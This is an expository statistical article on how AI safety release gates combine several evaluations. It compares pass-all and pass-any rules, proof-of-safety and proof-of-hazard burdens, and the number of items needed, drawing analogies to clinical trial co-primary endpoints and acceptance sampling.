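# Pass-all and pass-any rules for AI safety evaluations: error rates, correlation and the number of test items

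## What a safety gate decides and how it can err

A safety gate is a rule for deciding, from test results, whether an AI model may go into use. The model's developer, a regulator or an outside tester may apply it. A model that refuses to help with weapons can still leak private data, so testers usually measure several kinds of unsafe behaviour separately, and the gate has to combine the results. Under a pass-all (conjunctive) rule, the model must pass every evaluation. Under a pass-any (disjunctive) rule, one pass is enough. An r-of-k rule lies between them and requires the model to pass at least r of its k evaluations.

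Drug regulators face the same choice when a trial has several endpoints, the outcomes used to judge a treatment. The US FDA's guidance to companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), gives an example of each rule. One way to show that a migraine drug works is to show an effect on both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. For a burn treatment, either faster wound closure or less scarring could be enough.

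Each item in a gate is one test case, such as a prompt or a task, which a grader scores as a failure if the model behaves unsafely. An evaluation is a set of n items that measures one kind of unsafe behaviour. The model's failure rate, p, is the share of unsafe results it would give over the whole population of items from which the testers drew their n. This rate must be below a limit, p0. Testers never observe p itself, so they have to infer whether it is below p0 from a result such as two failures in 50 items.

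Suppose a developer runs five evaluations, covering help with weapons, malicious code, leaks of private data, encouragement of self-harm and deception of users. Each has 50 items, and a model is acceptable if its failure rate is below the 1% limit on all five.

A failure rate depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the rate can change with the method of provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat the testers assume and the sampling method, even when the model stays the same. The effect can be large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When other testers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited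 71% at the first attempt. A gate's statistics account only for chance in which items are drawn, so a limit of 1% always means 1% under the procedure in use.

### The two errors

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) describes two ways a release gate can fail. It can clear a model that violates the requirement (a false pass) or reject a model that meets it (a false rejection). Pollanen adds that the common rule that every test must pass guards only against false passes.

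Statisticians treat such decisions as tests of a null hypothesis, a statement they reject only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely were it true. In the simplest drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. The significance level, α, is the highest probability of a Type I error that the investigators allow. According to the FDA, trials most often use 0.05 for tests that look for a difference in either direction and 0.025 for tests that look only for a benefit. The calculations below use 0.05 for tests in one direction.

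Power is the probability that a study succeeds when an effect of a stated size exists. For a gate, it is the probability that a model with stated, acceptable failure rates passes. The rates must be stated because a model that fails once in 10,000 items is far more likely to pass than one whose failure rate is just under the limit. The textbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing* defines power as a function, with one value for every possible value of the unknown quantity.

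Factory inspectors usually decide whether to accept or reject a batch of goods after examining a sample. They name the risk of each of these errors after the party it harms.

| | Safety gate | Drug trial | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad case | the model breaches a limit | the drug has no effect | the lot has too many defectives |
| The bad case gets through | false pass | Type I error | consumer's risk |
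| A good case is stopped | false rejection | Type II error | producer's risk |
| Chance that a good case gets through | power | power | one minus the producer's risk |

The labels "Type I" and "Type II" can swap meanings between fields. In NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, the Type I error is the producer's risk and the Type II error the consumer's. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) reverses them. Its example is an upholstery fabric that must meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard, so accepting a bad fabric means rejecting a true null hypothesis, which is a Type I error. Pollanen follows the handbook's convention and counts it as a Type II error when an unacceptable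 model passes a test. All three are correct, given their null hypotheses. "False pass" and "false rejection" are safer terms because they keep their meaning whichever null hypothesis the testers choose.

### Who carries the burden of proof

The choice of null hypothesis determines which conclusion stands when the evidence is weak. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, contrasts two traditions. Lot inspectors presume that goods are acceptable and reject them only on evidence that they are bad, while defence testers have traditionally presumed that a system falls short of its requirement until the data show otherwise. Toxicology has the same split. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, lists "proof of hazard vs. proof of safety" among the contradictions in the field's statistical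 practice.

AI gates can also be classed as proof-of-safety or proof-of-hazard. A proof-of-safety gate starts from the null hypothesis that the model's failure rate is 1% or more. The model passes only if it fails so few items that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well. A proof-of-hazard gate starts from the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1%. Testers raise an alarm if the model fails so many items that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of doing as badly. Otherwise, the model passes.

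A developer can truthfully report "all five tests passed" under either gate. Under proof of safety, the report means that the developer has evidence that each of the five limits is met. Under proof of hazard, it means that nobody found significant evidence of a breach, which can also happen when the testing is weak. The FDA notes in its guidance that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true, because, for example, the sample may have been too small.

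The two gates also combine their tests in opposite ways. For proof of safety, the overall null hypothesis is that the model breaches at least one of the five limits, and testers reject it only if they can reject a breach of every limit. This is an intersection-union test, and Berger proved that it needs no stricter significance level for each part. For proof of hazard, the overall null hypothesis is that the model respects all five limits. Testers reject it if they find a significant breach of any one limit, so the alarm is a union-intersection test.

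A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis holds. *Non-parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* describes a union-intersection test as significant if the smallest p-value is significant, and an intersection-union test as significant if the largest is.

Noise in the data affects the two gates differently. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an updated model whose true score has dropped by 0.20, when the developer tolerates a drop of 0.05. The test measures the change with a standard error of 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the data show excessive harm lets it through about 56% of the time. A rule that demands evidence of a tolerable drop lets it through less than 0.1% of the time. Cutting the number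 of test examples to a quarter doubles the standard error. By the same formulas, the first probability then rises to 81% and the second to 0.8%, which is still under the second rule's 5% ceiling.

A developer who wants to release a model therefore benefits from having few test items or a noisy grader under proof of hazard, but is held back by them under proof of safety, because the model cannot pass until there is enough evidence that it is safe.

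### Fifty items under each burden

In the running example, the number of failures in an evaluation follows the binomial distribution as long as the items are independent. The probability of exactly x failures in n items is

C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) counts the ways of choosing x items out of n.

Under the proof-of-hazard gate, the testers raise the alarm at three or more failures in 50 items. A model whose failure rate is exactly 1% has no failures with probability 60.5%, one with probability 30.6% and two with probability 7.6%. It has two or more failures 8.9% of the time, which is too often to count as significant at the 5% level, and three or more 1.4% of the time. A model with two failures therefore passes, even though its observed failure rate is 4%.

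Suppose the true failure rate is 3%, three times the limit. The chances of zero, one and two failures are 21.8%, 33.7% and 25.6%, so the model passes this evaluation 81% of the time. Under a pass-all rule, it also passes the whole gate 81% of the time if it never fails on the other four evaluations. If its failure rate is three times the limit on all five evaluations, and the draws of items are independent, it still passes the gate with probability 0.81⁵, or about 35%.

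Quality inspectors would plot these figures as an operating characteristic curve, which shows the probability of acceptance at each true defect rate. For a single evaluation of 50 items with an alarm at three failures, that probability is 99% for a model at the limit, 81% at a failure rate of 3%, 54% at 5% and 11% at 10%. The failure rate has to reach about 12% before the testers have a 95% chance of catching the model.

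Fewer items make the gate even easier to pass. The table shows the results for a model with a 3% failure rate on every evaluation, with each alarm still at the 5% significance level.

| Items per evaluation | Failures that raise the alarm | Chance of passing one evaluation | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or more | 97% | 84% |
| 20 | 2 or more | 88% | 53% |
| 50 | 3 or more | 81% | 35% |
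| 200 | 6 or more | 44% | 2% |

There are small reversals in the trend between these sizes because the alarm threshold can change only by a whole number of failures. The trend is clear at the extreme, since an evaluation with no items would never raise an alarm.

The usual correction for running several tests makes the gate more likely to pass a model that exceeds the limit. With five evaluations, a model exactly at the limit on each has about a 7% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The correction reduces that chance by dividing the 5% significance level among the tests, which holds each to 1%. Three failures in 50 are then no longer significant, and it takes four to trigger an alarm. False alarms become rarer, but a model with a 3% failure rate now passes each evaluation 94% of the time and all five 72% of the time, up from 35%.

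Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. They split the test data into slices, such as languages or customer groups, and gave a new model a score drop of 0.022 on one slice, where the developer tolerated 0.02. Each slice had 512 examples, and the harm alarm divided its 5% false-alarm limit among the slices. The alarm missed the harmful model 92.7% of the time with one slice, 98.9% with eight and 99.7% with 32, although the bad slice and the amount of data on it had not changed. An intersection-union test on the same 32 slices released the model 2.6% of the time. The miss rate was high even with one slice because any harm alarm will miss most breaches this small. The increase from there comes entirely from dividing the 5% among more slices.

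Under proof of safety, no model can pass a 50-item evaluation, however safe it is. To count as evidence of safety at the 5% level, a result must have a probability of at most 5% for a model with a failure rate of exactly 1%. The best possible result is zero failures, and such a model achieves it 60.5% of the time. Zero failures in 50 items shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 5.8%. Because no model can pass, the gate's power is zero for every model, and so is its false-pass rate.

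A simpler rule compares the observed failure rate with the limit, without testing for significance. With 50 items, this rule allows no failures, since a single failure is already 2%. The model with a 3% failure rate then passes one evaluation 22% of the time, down from 81%. But a pass is still not evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, for the reason just given, and a model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails the evaluation 22% of the time. Under this rule, both error rates result from the number of items rather than from a deliberate choice.

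Requiring proof of safety can fail a system that is safe enough, even when the sample is large enough to allow a pass. Truett considers a requirement that a system succeed at least 90% of the time, with 50 tests available and a consumer's risk (the chance of passing a system that falls short) of at most 10%. The testers can then allow only one failure, and a system that fails 5% of the time, half of what the requirement permits, passes only 28% of the time. Truett attributes the problem to specifying a single number, and advises testers to choose both a performance that should pass and one that should fail. If a 10% failure rate should pass and a 20% rate should fail, 86 tests with up to 12 failures allowed hold the risk of failing the first and the risk of passing the second to about 10% each. A safety gate also needs two rates. The limit of 1% is the rate that should fail, and the developer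 must also name a lower one, perhaps 0.1%, at which a model should usually pass.

### Trials and gates

Drug trials and AI gates are comparable because both turn several uncertain results into one decision, which can be a wrong approval or a wrong rejection. But a trial compares a treatment with a control group, while a gate like the one in the example compares one model with a fixed limit.

That difference affects the number of items needed, because a control group adds chance variation. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Bounding a single model's failure rate at 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. Some tests fall between these two designs. The FDA notes that in certain vaccine trials the null hypothesis may include a minimum worthwhile effect, which adds a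 fixed limit to a comparison of two groups. The gate that Zhang and colleagues propose compares a new model with the one already in service, as a trial would, but runs both on the same examples. When the two models tend to do poorly on the same examples, much of the chance variation cancels out of the difference between their results.

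## Requiring every evaluation to pass

When a pass-all gate requires proof of safety, using five tests instead of one doesn't mean each test has to be stricter. Five tests give five chances of a misleading result, but extra tests can only make the gate harder to pass, so they cannot raise the chance that a bad model gets through.

### Why tests at level α make a gate at level α

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₖ for the model's true failure rates on the k evaluations, and p₀ for the limit. Evaluation i has the null hypothesis H₀ᵢ: pᵢ ≥ p₀ and the alternative H₁ᵢ: pᵢ < p₀. The gate as a whole tests

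H₀: pᵢ ≥ p₀ for at least one i

against

H₁: pᵢ < p₀ for every i.

In set notation, H₀ is the union H₀₁ ∪ … ∪ H₀ₖ, and H₁ is the intersection H₁₁ ∩ … ∩ H₁ₖ. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* (2024) uses the same hypotheses for a drug that must work on every endpoint, and calls the decision rule "all-or-none".

Suppose that each of the k tests has significance level α, and let Aᵢ be the event that the model passes evaluation i. If H₀ is true, there is at least one evaluation, say number j, on which the model breaches the limit. To get through the gate the model must pass all k evaluations, including number j. The probability that several events all happen is never greater than the probability of any one of them, so

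P(A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ) ≤ P(Aⱼ) ≤ α.

The gate therefore has level α. The argument does not involve multiplying probabilities, and it holds however the k results depend on each other, including when they are independent or when they rise and fall together because one grader scored all of them.

This is the first theorem in Berger's 1980 report, which appeared in the journal *Technometrics* in 1982. Berger thought the test too simple to be new, but had not found it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. The upholstery example shows why it is useful that the test assumes nothing about dependence. Berger took nine standards for the fabric from a 1978 handbook of the American Society for Testing and Materials. The fabric must have a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, withstand 15,000 cycles of abrasion, shrink by no more than 5% and stretch by no more than 2%, keep its colour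 under water, rubbing and light, and pass a flammability test. Some of these measurements are continuous and suit a t-test, while others are counts of how many pieces pass and suit a binomial test. Some are probably correlated. Nine separate tests are easy to run, whereas a realistic joint model of all nine measurements would, as Berger points out, be very difficult to build.

The same holds for the gate in the running example. Even if human experts judge whether the model helped with a weapon and a program searches the model's output for private data, nobody has to work out how the two scores are correlated.

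The proof also allows a different level for each evaluation. If the weapons evaluation has level 1% and the other four have level 5%, a model that breaches the weapons limit passes the gate at most 1% of the time, whatever its other results. If each limit is a 1% failure rate and no failures are permitted, the weapons evaluation needs 459 items and each of the others needs 299.

The proof assumes that test j really has level α. If the grader misses failures on the one evaluation where the model is unsafe, the other four offer no protection, because the model may be safe on all of them.

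### The worst case is a single breach

The first theorem gives an upper bound on the error rate, and Berger's second theorem shows that the bound is exact under mild conditions. Unacceptable products can pass with a probability as close to α as one likes when a single parameter is just at its limit and all the others are excellent.

To see why, suppose the first parameter is exactly at its limit, so the product passes that test with probability α and fails it with probability 1 − α. Suppose also that the other parameters improve until the product is almost certain to pass their tests. The probability of failing at least one test is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities of failure, which approaches 1 − α. The probability of passing every test is therefore at least α in the limit, and by the first theorem it cannot be more.

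The argument holds only if each test's power depends on its own parameter alone and approaches one as that parameter improves. Berger notes that one-sided t-tests and binomial tests meet both conditions. A standard with both an upper and a lower bound, such as the fabric's limits on shrinking and stretching, does not, because even a product in the middle of the permitted range has some chance of failing.

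The conditions hold exactly in the running example, since a model with a failure rate of zero is certain to pass. Suppose each evaluation has 299 items and the model may not fail any of them. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes one evaluation with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. With 298 items the probability would be just over 5%, so 299 is the smallest number of items that keeps it below 5%. The table gives the chance of a false pass for models with a failure rate exactly at the 1% limit on some evaluations and zero on the rest, if the draws of items are independent.

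| Limits breached | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.012% |
| 4 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 0.00003% |

The last figure is about 3 in 10 million. With the same items and the same α, the gate is thus more than 100,000 times as likely to pass a model with one breach as a model with five. Dependence between the results narrows this gap. If a model always passed either all five evaluations or none, a model with five breaches would also pass 5% of the time.

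For the chance of a false pass to reach 5%, the breach must also be marginal and the other results nearly flawless. If the model fails on 2% of items instead of 1% in the evaluation it should fail, its chance of passing the gate drops to 0.24%, and at 3% it drops to about 1 in 9,000. If the model fails on exactly 1% of items in that evaluation but also on 0.1% in each of the other four, it will often fail one of those four, and its chance of passing the gate drops to 1.5%.

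### Whether a better rule exists at the same level

The gate is very strict with models that have several breaches, but no rule in a large class can pass more good models than the gate does while keeping the false-pass probability at or below 5% for every bad one. The statistician Erich Lehmann showed this in 1952, and Berger's report reviews his result.

Lehmann assumed that each parameter has its own test statistic, with larger values indicating better results, and that the statistics have a joint probability density. The distribution of each statistic must depend only on its own parameter, and the statistic must converge to its best possible value as the parameter does. An improvement in the parameters must never make a good set of results less likely. Berger gives independent t-statistics for normal means as an example that satisfies this last condition.

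Under these conditions, the pass-all rule is uniformly most powerful among non-randomised rules with a monotone rejection region. This means that no other rule in that class, at the same level, gives any acceptable product a higher chance of passing. A rule is non-randomised if its decision depends only on the data. Its rejection region is monotone if, whenever a set of results passes, any set that is at least as good on every test also passes.

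Lehmann's result does not strictly cover the running example, because counts of failures have no density, but a direct argument reaches the same conclusion. Suppose the gate also passed models with one failure on the weapons evaluation and none elsewhere. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% on weapons and zero on everything else has at most one failure in 299 items about 20% of the time, so its chance of passing would be well above the 5% level. The same argument applies to any monotone rule that allows a failure on any evaluation. With 299 items per evaluation, allowing no failures is therefore the most lenient monotone rule that meets the 5% level.

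Rules that are not monotone can accept more results than the pass-all rule. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed tests for normally distributed data with known covariances that have exactly the same level as the pass-all rule and a higher chance of passing every acceptable case. These tests accept every result that the pass-all rule accepts, plus a region of weaker results in which the test statistics are in balance.

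The gains are largest where both rules have low power. Liu and Berger computed examples with two tests at a level of 10%. When the correlation between the two test statistics is about 0.1, their rule raises power from 18% to 22% at one point, but only from 63.3% to 64.3% at a point further from the limits, and there is no visible gain once power is above 90%. The improvement is greater when the correlation is strongly negative. At a correlation of about −0.9, power rises from 1% to 15% in one case, but only from 52.8% to 53.6% in another.

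In the running example, one such rule would pass a model with either no failures in any of the five evaluations or exactly one failure in each. The chance of a false pass still never exceeds 4.95%. The model that is hardest to catch breaches the limit in one evaluation and never fails in the other four, so it cannot produce one failure in each. A model bad enough to produce that pattern often was already very unlikely to pass. For a model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.3% on every evaluation, the chance of passing rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. But the gate now releases a model with five failures and stops one with a single failure in 1,495 items. A model with one failure in each of four evaluations would pass only if it also failed exactly one item in the fifth. No developer could defend such decisions to the public.

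Clinical trial statisticians have faced the same problem. In *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues (2007) rejected an earlier proposal under which a drug with p-values of 0.06 and 0.06 might succeed while one with p-values of 0.00006 and 0.06 would not.

### The dispute over relaxing each test

If no monotone rule is more lenient at the same level, the only way to make a pass-all gate more lenient without adding items is to change what the level refers to. Trial statisticians have argued about this for decades because the pass-all rule reduces power, since an effective drug has several chances to fail.

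Endpoints are called co-primary when a drug must show an effect on all of them. The FDA gives combination vaccines as an example, since their trials are usually meant to show protection against each disease. According to its guidance, co-primary endpoints create no multiplicity problem because there is only one way for the trial to succeed, so each endpoint is tested at the ordinary α. The FDA acknowledges that requiring an effect on every endpoint reduces power, and it advises against using more than two co-primary endpoints without a strong clinical reason. But it rejects the suggestion to compensate by testing each endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05. In its view, a looser test could make it harder to interpret the drug's effect on each aspect of the disease, when all of these aspects are critical to showing that the drug works.

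Offen and colleagues wrote on behalf of a team that the US pharmaceutical industry's trade association had set up in 2003. They listed many disorders for which regulators had required several co-primary endpoints, including Alzheimer's disease, asthma, migraine and glaucoma, and noted that vaccines often need ten or more. They accepted the proof that the strict rule has level α, but objected that the worst case requires a drug with no effect on one endpoint and an unlimited effect on the others, and that no such drug exists.

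#### Setting the level for a drug that does nothing

Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, use a simple example to argue for relaxing the level of each test. If a drug has no effect on either of two endpoints, and the tests are independent and each has a level of 0.025, the drug succeeds on both with probability 0.025², or 0.0625%. That is 40 times stricter than the usual 2.5%. Testing each endpoint at √0.025, about 0.158, would give much higher power and bring the probability back up to 2.5% (misprinted as 0.025% in their text). They add that the right adjustment, which an analyst can calculate from the data, depends on how strongly the two tests depend on each other.

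Niehaus and colleagues agree with the FDA that each test needs level α if the goal is assurance of an effect on every endpoint. But in their calculation they count an approval as a mistake only if the drug does nothing, while the FDA also counts the approval of a drug that works on one endpoint and not the other. Under their rule, a drug that works very well on one endpoint and not at all on the other would be approved 15.8% of the time.

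The same relaxation in the running example would set the significance level of each of the five tests to 0.05^(1/5), about 0.55. Each evaluation would then require 60 items without a failure, down from 299. A model exactly at the limit on all five evaluations would pass the gate 4.9% of the time, as intended. But a model that barely exceeds one limit and never fails on the other four would pass about 55% of the time. Even if its failure rate on that one evaluation were 3%, it would pass 16% of the time.

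Five evaluations of 60 items make 300 items in total, almost exactly the number a single evaluation needs to show that a failure rate is below 1%. A run of 300 items without a failure is good evidence that the average failure rate over the five kinds of behaviour is below 1%, but it is much weaker evidence about any one of them. From 60 items without a failure, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on that evaluation is below 4.9%.

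Unlike the strict rule, the relaxed rule also depends on the five results being independent. If they always agreed, a model at the limit on all five evaluations would pass 55% of the time, so the rule would miss even its own target.

#### Testing the average

An approach that tests the average openly is the global statistical test, which dates from 1984. It combines several endpoints into one statistic. Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, compared it with co-primary analysis. Their version takes the separate test statistics z₁, …, zₖ, averages them, and divides by the standard error of that average:

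z̄ / √([1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k),

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of endpoints. Dickson and colleagues describe co-primary analysis as testing an "AND" hypothesis and the global test as testing an "AVERAGE" hypothesis.

They simulated a trial in which 32 patients each received both the drug and a placebo at different times, and generated 10,000 data sets for each scenario. The tests allowed a 5% chance of a false finding of benefit. When the drug had the same moderate effect on two endpoints with a correlation of 0.4, the global test succeeded 95% of the time and the co-primary analysis 77%. When the drug had no effect on either endpoint, the global test succeeded 5% of the time and the co-primary analysis 0.7%. Dickson and colleagues consider the 0.7% rate too strict. They argue that regulators should either raise α for co-primary endpoints or stop requiring them. By their calculation,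 two endpoints with a correlation of 30% would each need a two-sided α of 0.219 to keep the chance that a useless drug succeeds at 2.5%.

In one of their scenarios, which is equivalent to a hidden failure, the drug affected only one of the two endpoints, and the correlation between them was 0.9. The co-primary analysis declared success in 5% of the data sets and the global test in 41%. That 41% is power for a rare disease in which any overall improvement is welcome, but it is the rate of false passes for a safety gate, because the endpoint without an effect corresponds to a breached limit.

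However, the global test can also fail when one endpoint would pass on its own. In one of the worked examples, the first of three endpoints has a p-value of 0.049, the other two show no effect, and the combined p-value is 0.39. Averaging can obscure a single result that differs from the rest, whether it is a bad result among several good ones or a good result among several indifferent ones.

#### Averaging the error rate

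Chuang-Stein and colleagues proposed a compromise, which Offen and colleagues recommend for diseases where a single endpoint is not enough. It keeps the "AND" hypothesis but controls the average false-positive rate over several kinds of bad drug, instead of the maximum. With two endpoints there are three kinds: drugs that work perfectly on only the first endpoint, on only the second, or on neither. If the tests are independent and each has level a, these drugs pass both tests with probabilities a, a and a². Setting the average of the three to 0.025 gives a level of about 0.037 for each test.

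The permitted level rises quickly with the number of endpoints. Offen and colleagues list 0.055 for three uncorrelated endpoints, 0.082 for four and 0.121 for five. With five endpoints, a drug can lack at least one effect in 31 ways, but it lacks exactly one in only five of them. Drugs that lack several effects almost never succeed, so they lower the average error rate and allow a higher rate for drugs that lack only one. *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations* (Ristl, Urach and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method cuts the sample size needed for 80% power by 10% to 30% for two to five moderately correlated endpoints.

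For k independent tests, the error rates over all 2ᵏ − 1 of these patterns sum to (1 + a)ᵏ − 1. With five evaluations and an average error rate of 5%, the equation (1 + a)⁵ − 1 = 31 × 0.05 gives a level a of about 0.206. To pass, a model would need no failures in 158 items on each evaluation, and a model with a single breach at the limit would pass 20% of the time.

This average gives all 31 patterns equal weight, which assumes that each is equally likely among bad models. Single breaches therefore get only 16% of the total weight. A developer who has already trained a model to avoid all five kinds of unsafe behaviour might reasonably expect single breaches to make up a larger share, with one missed problem more common than five. The average error rate over the models actually evaluated would then be well above 5%.

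#### Ruling out extreme cases

Another way to relax the tests is to calculate the maximum error rate over realistic drugs only. Offen and colleagues considered drugs whose effect on any endpoint is at most 0.5 to 1 standard deviations. They found that this makes almost no difference in trials with more than 50 patients per group, because the threshold for the test statistic on each endpoint is then very close to the strict rule's 1.96.

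The gain is larger in the running example. If the developer assumes that no model has a failure rate below 0.1% on any evaluation, 214 items per evaluation are enough to keep the false-pass probability at 5%, because a model with one breach will sometimes fail on the other four evaluations. If the assumption is wrong and the model is flawless on those four, it passes 11.6% of the time. The assumption is harder to justify here than for drugs, because no drug has an unlimited effect, whereas a model can easily have a failure rate of practically zero on a behaviour that its training has eliminated.

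Ristl and colleagues describe another compromise, by Kordzakhia and others, which relaxes the test for one endpoint only if the drug has a highly significant effect on at least one other. The overall error rate then rises only slightly above α. But in a safety gate, this rule would relax the weapons test for a model that had done extremely well on privacy, and in Berger's worst case, a breach in one area comes with very good results in the others.

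The table compares the rules for five independent evaluations that allow no failed items. The last two columns are for a model that breaches one limit and never fails on the other four evaluations.

| Rule for setting the level of each test | Items per evaluation | Passes with all five rates at 1% | Passes with one rate at 1% | Passes with one rate at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pass-all, 5% each | 299 | 0.00003% | 5% | 0.01% |
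| No failure rate assumed below 0.1% | 214 | 0.002% | 12% | 0.15% |
| Average error rate of 5% | 158 | 0.04% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 5% for a model at the limit on all five | 60 | 4.9% | 55% | 16% |

Participants at a 2004 workshop objected to relaxation partly because companies could add endpoints of their own to earn looser tests. Offen and colleagues replied in their report that regulators could refuse any adjustment for endpoints they had not asked for. AI developers would have the same incentive, and it would be stronger if they chose the evaluations themselves. Under the most relaxed rule in the table, adding five evaluations that the model is sure to pass would cut the weapons evaluation from 60 items to 30, and a model at the weapons limit would then pass 74% of the time.

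The other objection was that a drug could succeed without reaching the conventional 2.5% level on any endpoint. Offen and colleagues saw no contradiction, because consistently strong results on several endpoints together provide strong evidence. That reply is fair when the endpoints measure different aspects of one disease, but it does not apply to a gate whose evaluations cover separate harms, since a low rate of privacy leaks is no evidence that a model will refuse to help with a weapon.

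So the choice depends on what the evaluations measure. If a model must meet every limit to be acceptable, then a model with one breach is bad, and only the strict levels in the table hold its chance of passing to 5%. If several evaluations are versions of the same test, such as the same dangerous requests in different wording, the developer can merge them into one evaluation with one limit before testing starts. Offen and colleagues likewise recommended first that regulators reduce the list of endpoints, and turned to looser tests only where that was impossible.

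### When separate claims need a correction

Advice to correct for multiple tests also appears in the AI literature. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) assess the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability with a one-sided test of whether its success rate is below a threshold p₀. This is the proof-of-safety test, with success at a dangerous task counted as a failure of the evaluation. They find that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability as absent had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. They also derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluations of several capabilities at once.

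The usual correction, Bonferroni, divides α among the tests. Whether a developer needs it depends on how they use the results. Suppose the developer publishes a separate claim, "failure rate below 1%", for each evaluation the model passes, and says nothing about the others. If the model's failure rate is exactly 1% on all five evaluations, it has a 5% chance of passing each one, and the developer has a 22% chance of publishing at least one false claim. To keep that chance below 5%, the Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to 1%, which requires 459 items per evaluation with no failures.

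A single decision to release the model needs no such correction, by Berger's first theorem. Applying one would raise the total from 1,495 items to 2,295 and reduce the worst-case chance of a false pass from 5% to 1%. A developer who wants a rule that strict should choose the 1% level for that reason, not because there are five tests.

A developer can publish all five claims without a correction if it publishes them only when the model passes the whole gate. A published claim can then be false only if the model passed the gate despite a breach, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The developer needs a correction if it may publish some claims after the model has failed on others.

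The Simes test is less strict than Bonferroni's. An analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the overall null hypothesis, that the model meets none of the limits, if the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/m for any j. Rejection shows only that the model meets at least one limit, so on its own this is the wrong test for a pass-all gate.

Statisticians also use the Simes test to build procedures for separate claims, such as Hochberg's, which accepts all the claims if the largest p-value is at most α. If not, it drops the claim with the largest p-value and accepts the rest if the second-largest is at most α/2, and so on down to α/m for the smallest of the m p-values. Ristl and colleagues point out that procedures of this type include the pass-all rule, because they accept every claim whenever every test is significant at the full α. They also warn that the Simes test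 does not hold its level under every form of dependence. It does, for example, when the test statistics are normally distributed and none of their correlations are negative. The intersection-union test holds its level under any dependence.

Under Hochberg's procedure, a single failure in the running example prevents the developer from publishing any of the five claims. An evaluation with 299 items has a p-value of 0.0495 if the model has no failures and 0.199 if it has one. If the model has no failures on any evaluation, the developer may publish all five claims. If it has a single failure, on the privacy evaluation, the next-largest p-value must be at most 0.025 for the developer to publish the other four claims. It is 0.0495, so the developer may publish none of them, although the evidence for them has not changed. To keep some claims after one evaluation fails, the developer needs more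 items from the start.

Niehaus and colleagues propose applying a correction only across tests that inform the same decision. They observe that over all the decisions the FDA ever makes, at least one false positive is practically certain, and that an agency which tried to prevent this would almost never approve a new treatment. When a regulator decides whether to approve a drug for women, for example, a good result in men is neither necessary nor sufficient. By the same reasoning, a hospital that relies only on a model's privacy result faces a 5% risk of error from that test, however many others the developer ran, as long as the hospital would have looked at the privacy result whatever it showed. If the developer chose to show the hospital that result because it was the one that came out well, the number of other tests does matter.

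## Passing on any one evaluation, or on some of them

A developer who runs five evaluations and reports only the best result is applying a pass-any rule, even if unintentionally. An unsafe model then has five chances to pass, so test levels that are strict enough for a pass-all rule are too lenient.

### How extra tests add chances of a false pass

Under a pass-any rule, the gate tests

H₀: pᵢ ≥ p₀ for every i

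against

H₁: pᵢ < p₀ for at least one i.

The null hypothesis is now the intersection H₀₁ ∩ … ∩ H₀ₖ, and the gate rejects it if any one of the k tests rejects. In *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*, Roy (1953) developed this union-intersection principle for problems with several variables. Each extra test in a pass-any gate adds a chance of a false pass. The alarm in a proof-of-hazard gate has the same form, but its extra tests add chances of a false alarm instead.

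Suppose a model is exactly at the limit on all k evaluations and each test has level α. The model fails any one evaluation with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, it fails all of them with probability (1 − α)ᵏ, so the probability that it passes at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

The FDA calculates the chance of at least one false success for a drug that does nothing, when each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of a false success. The result is about 5% with two endpoints, 7% with three and 22% with ten. If the chance on each evaluation is 5%, as for the gates here, the result is 9.8% with two evaluations, 23% with five and 40% with ten.

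The Bonferroni correction brings this probability back down without assuming independence. If Aᵢ is the event that the model passes evaluation i, then

P(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ),

because the sum counts an outcome several times if the model passes several evaluations. If each test has level α/k, the sum is at most α. In the running example, this raises the number of items per evaluation from 299 to 459, as it did for separate claims.

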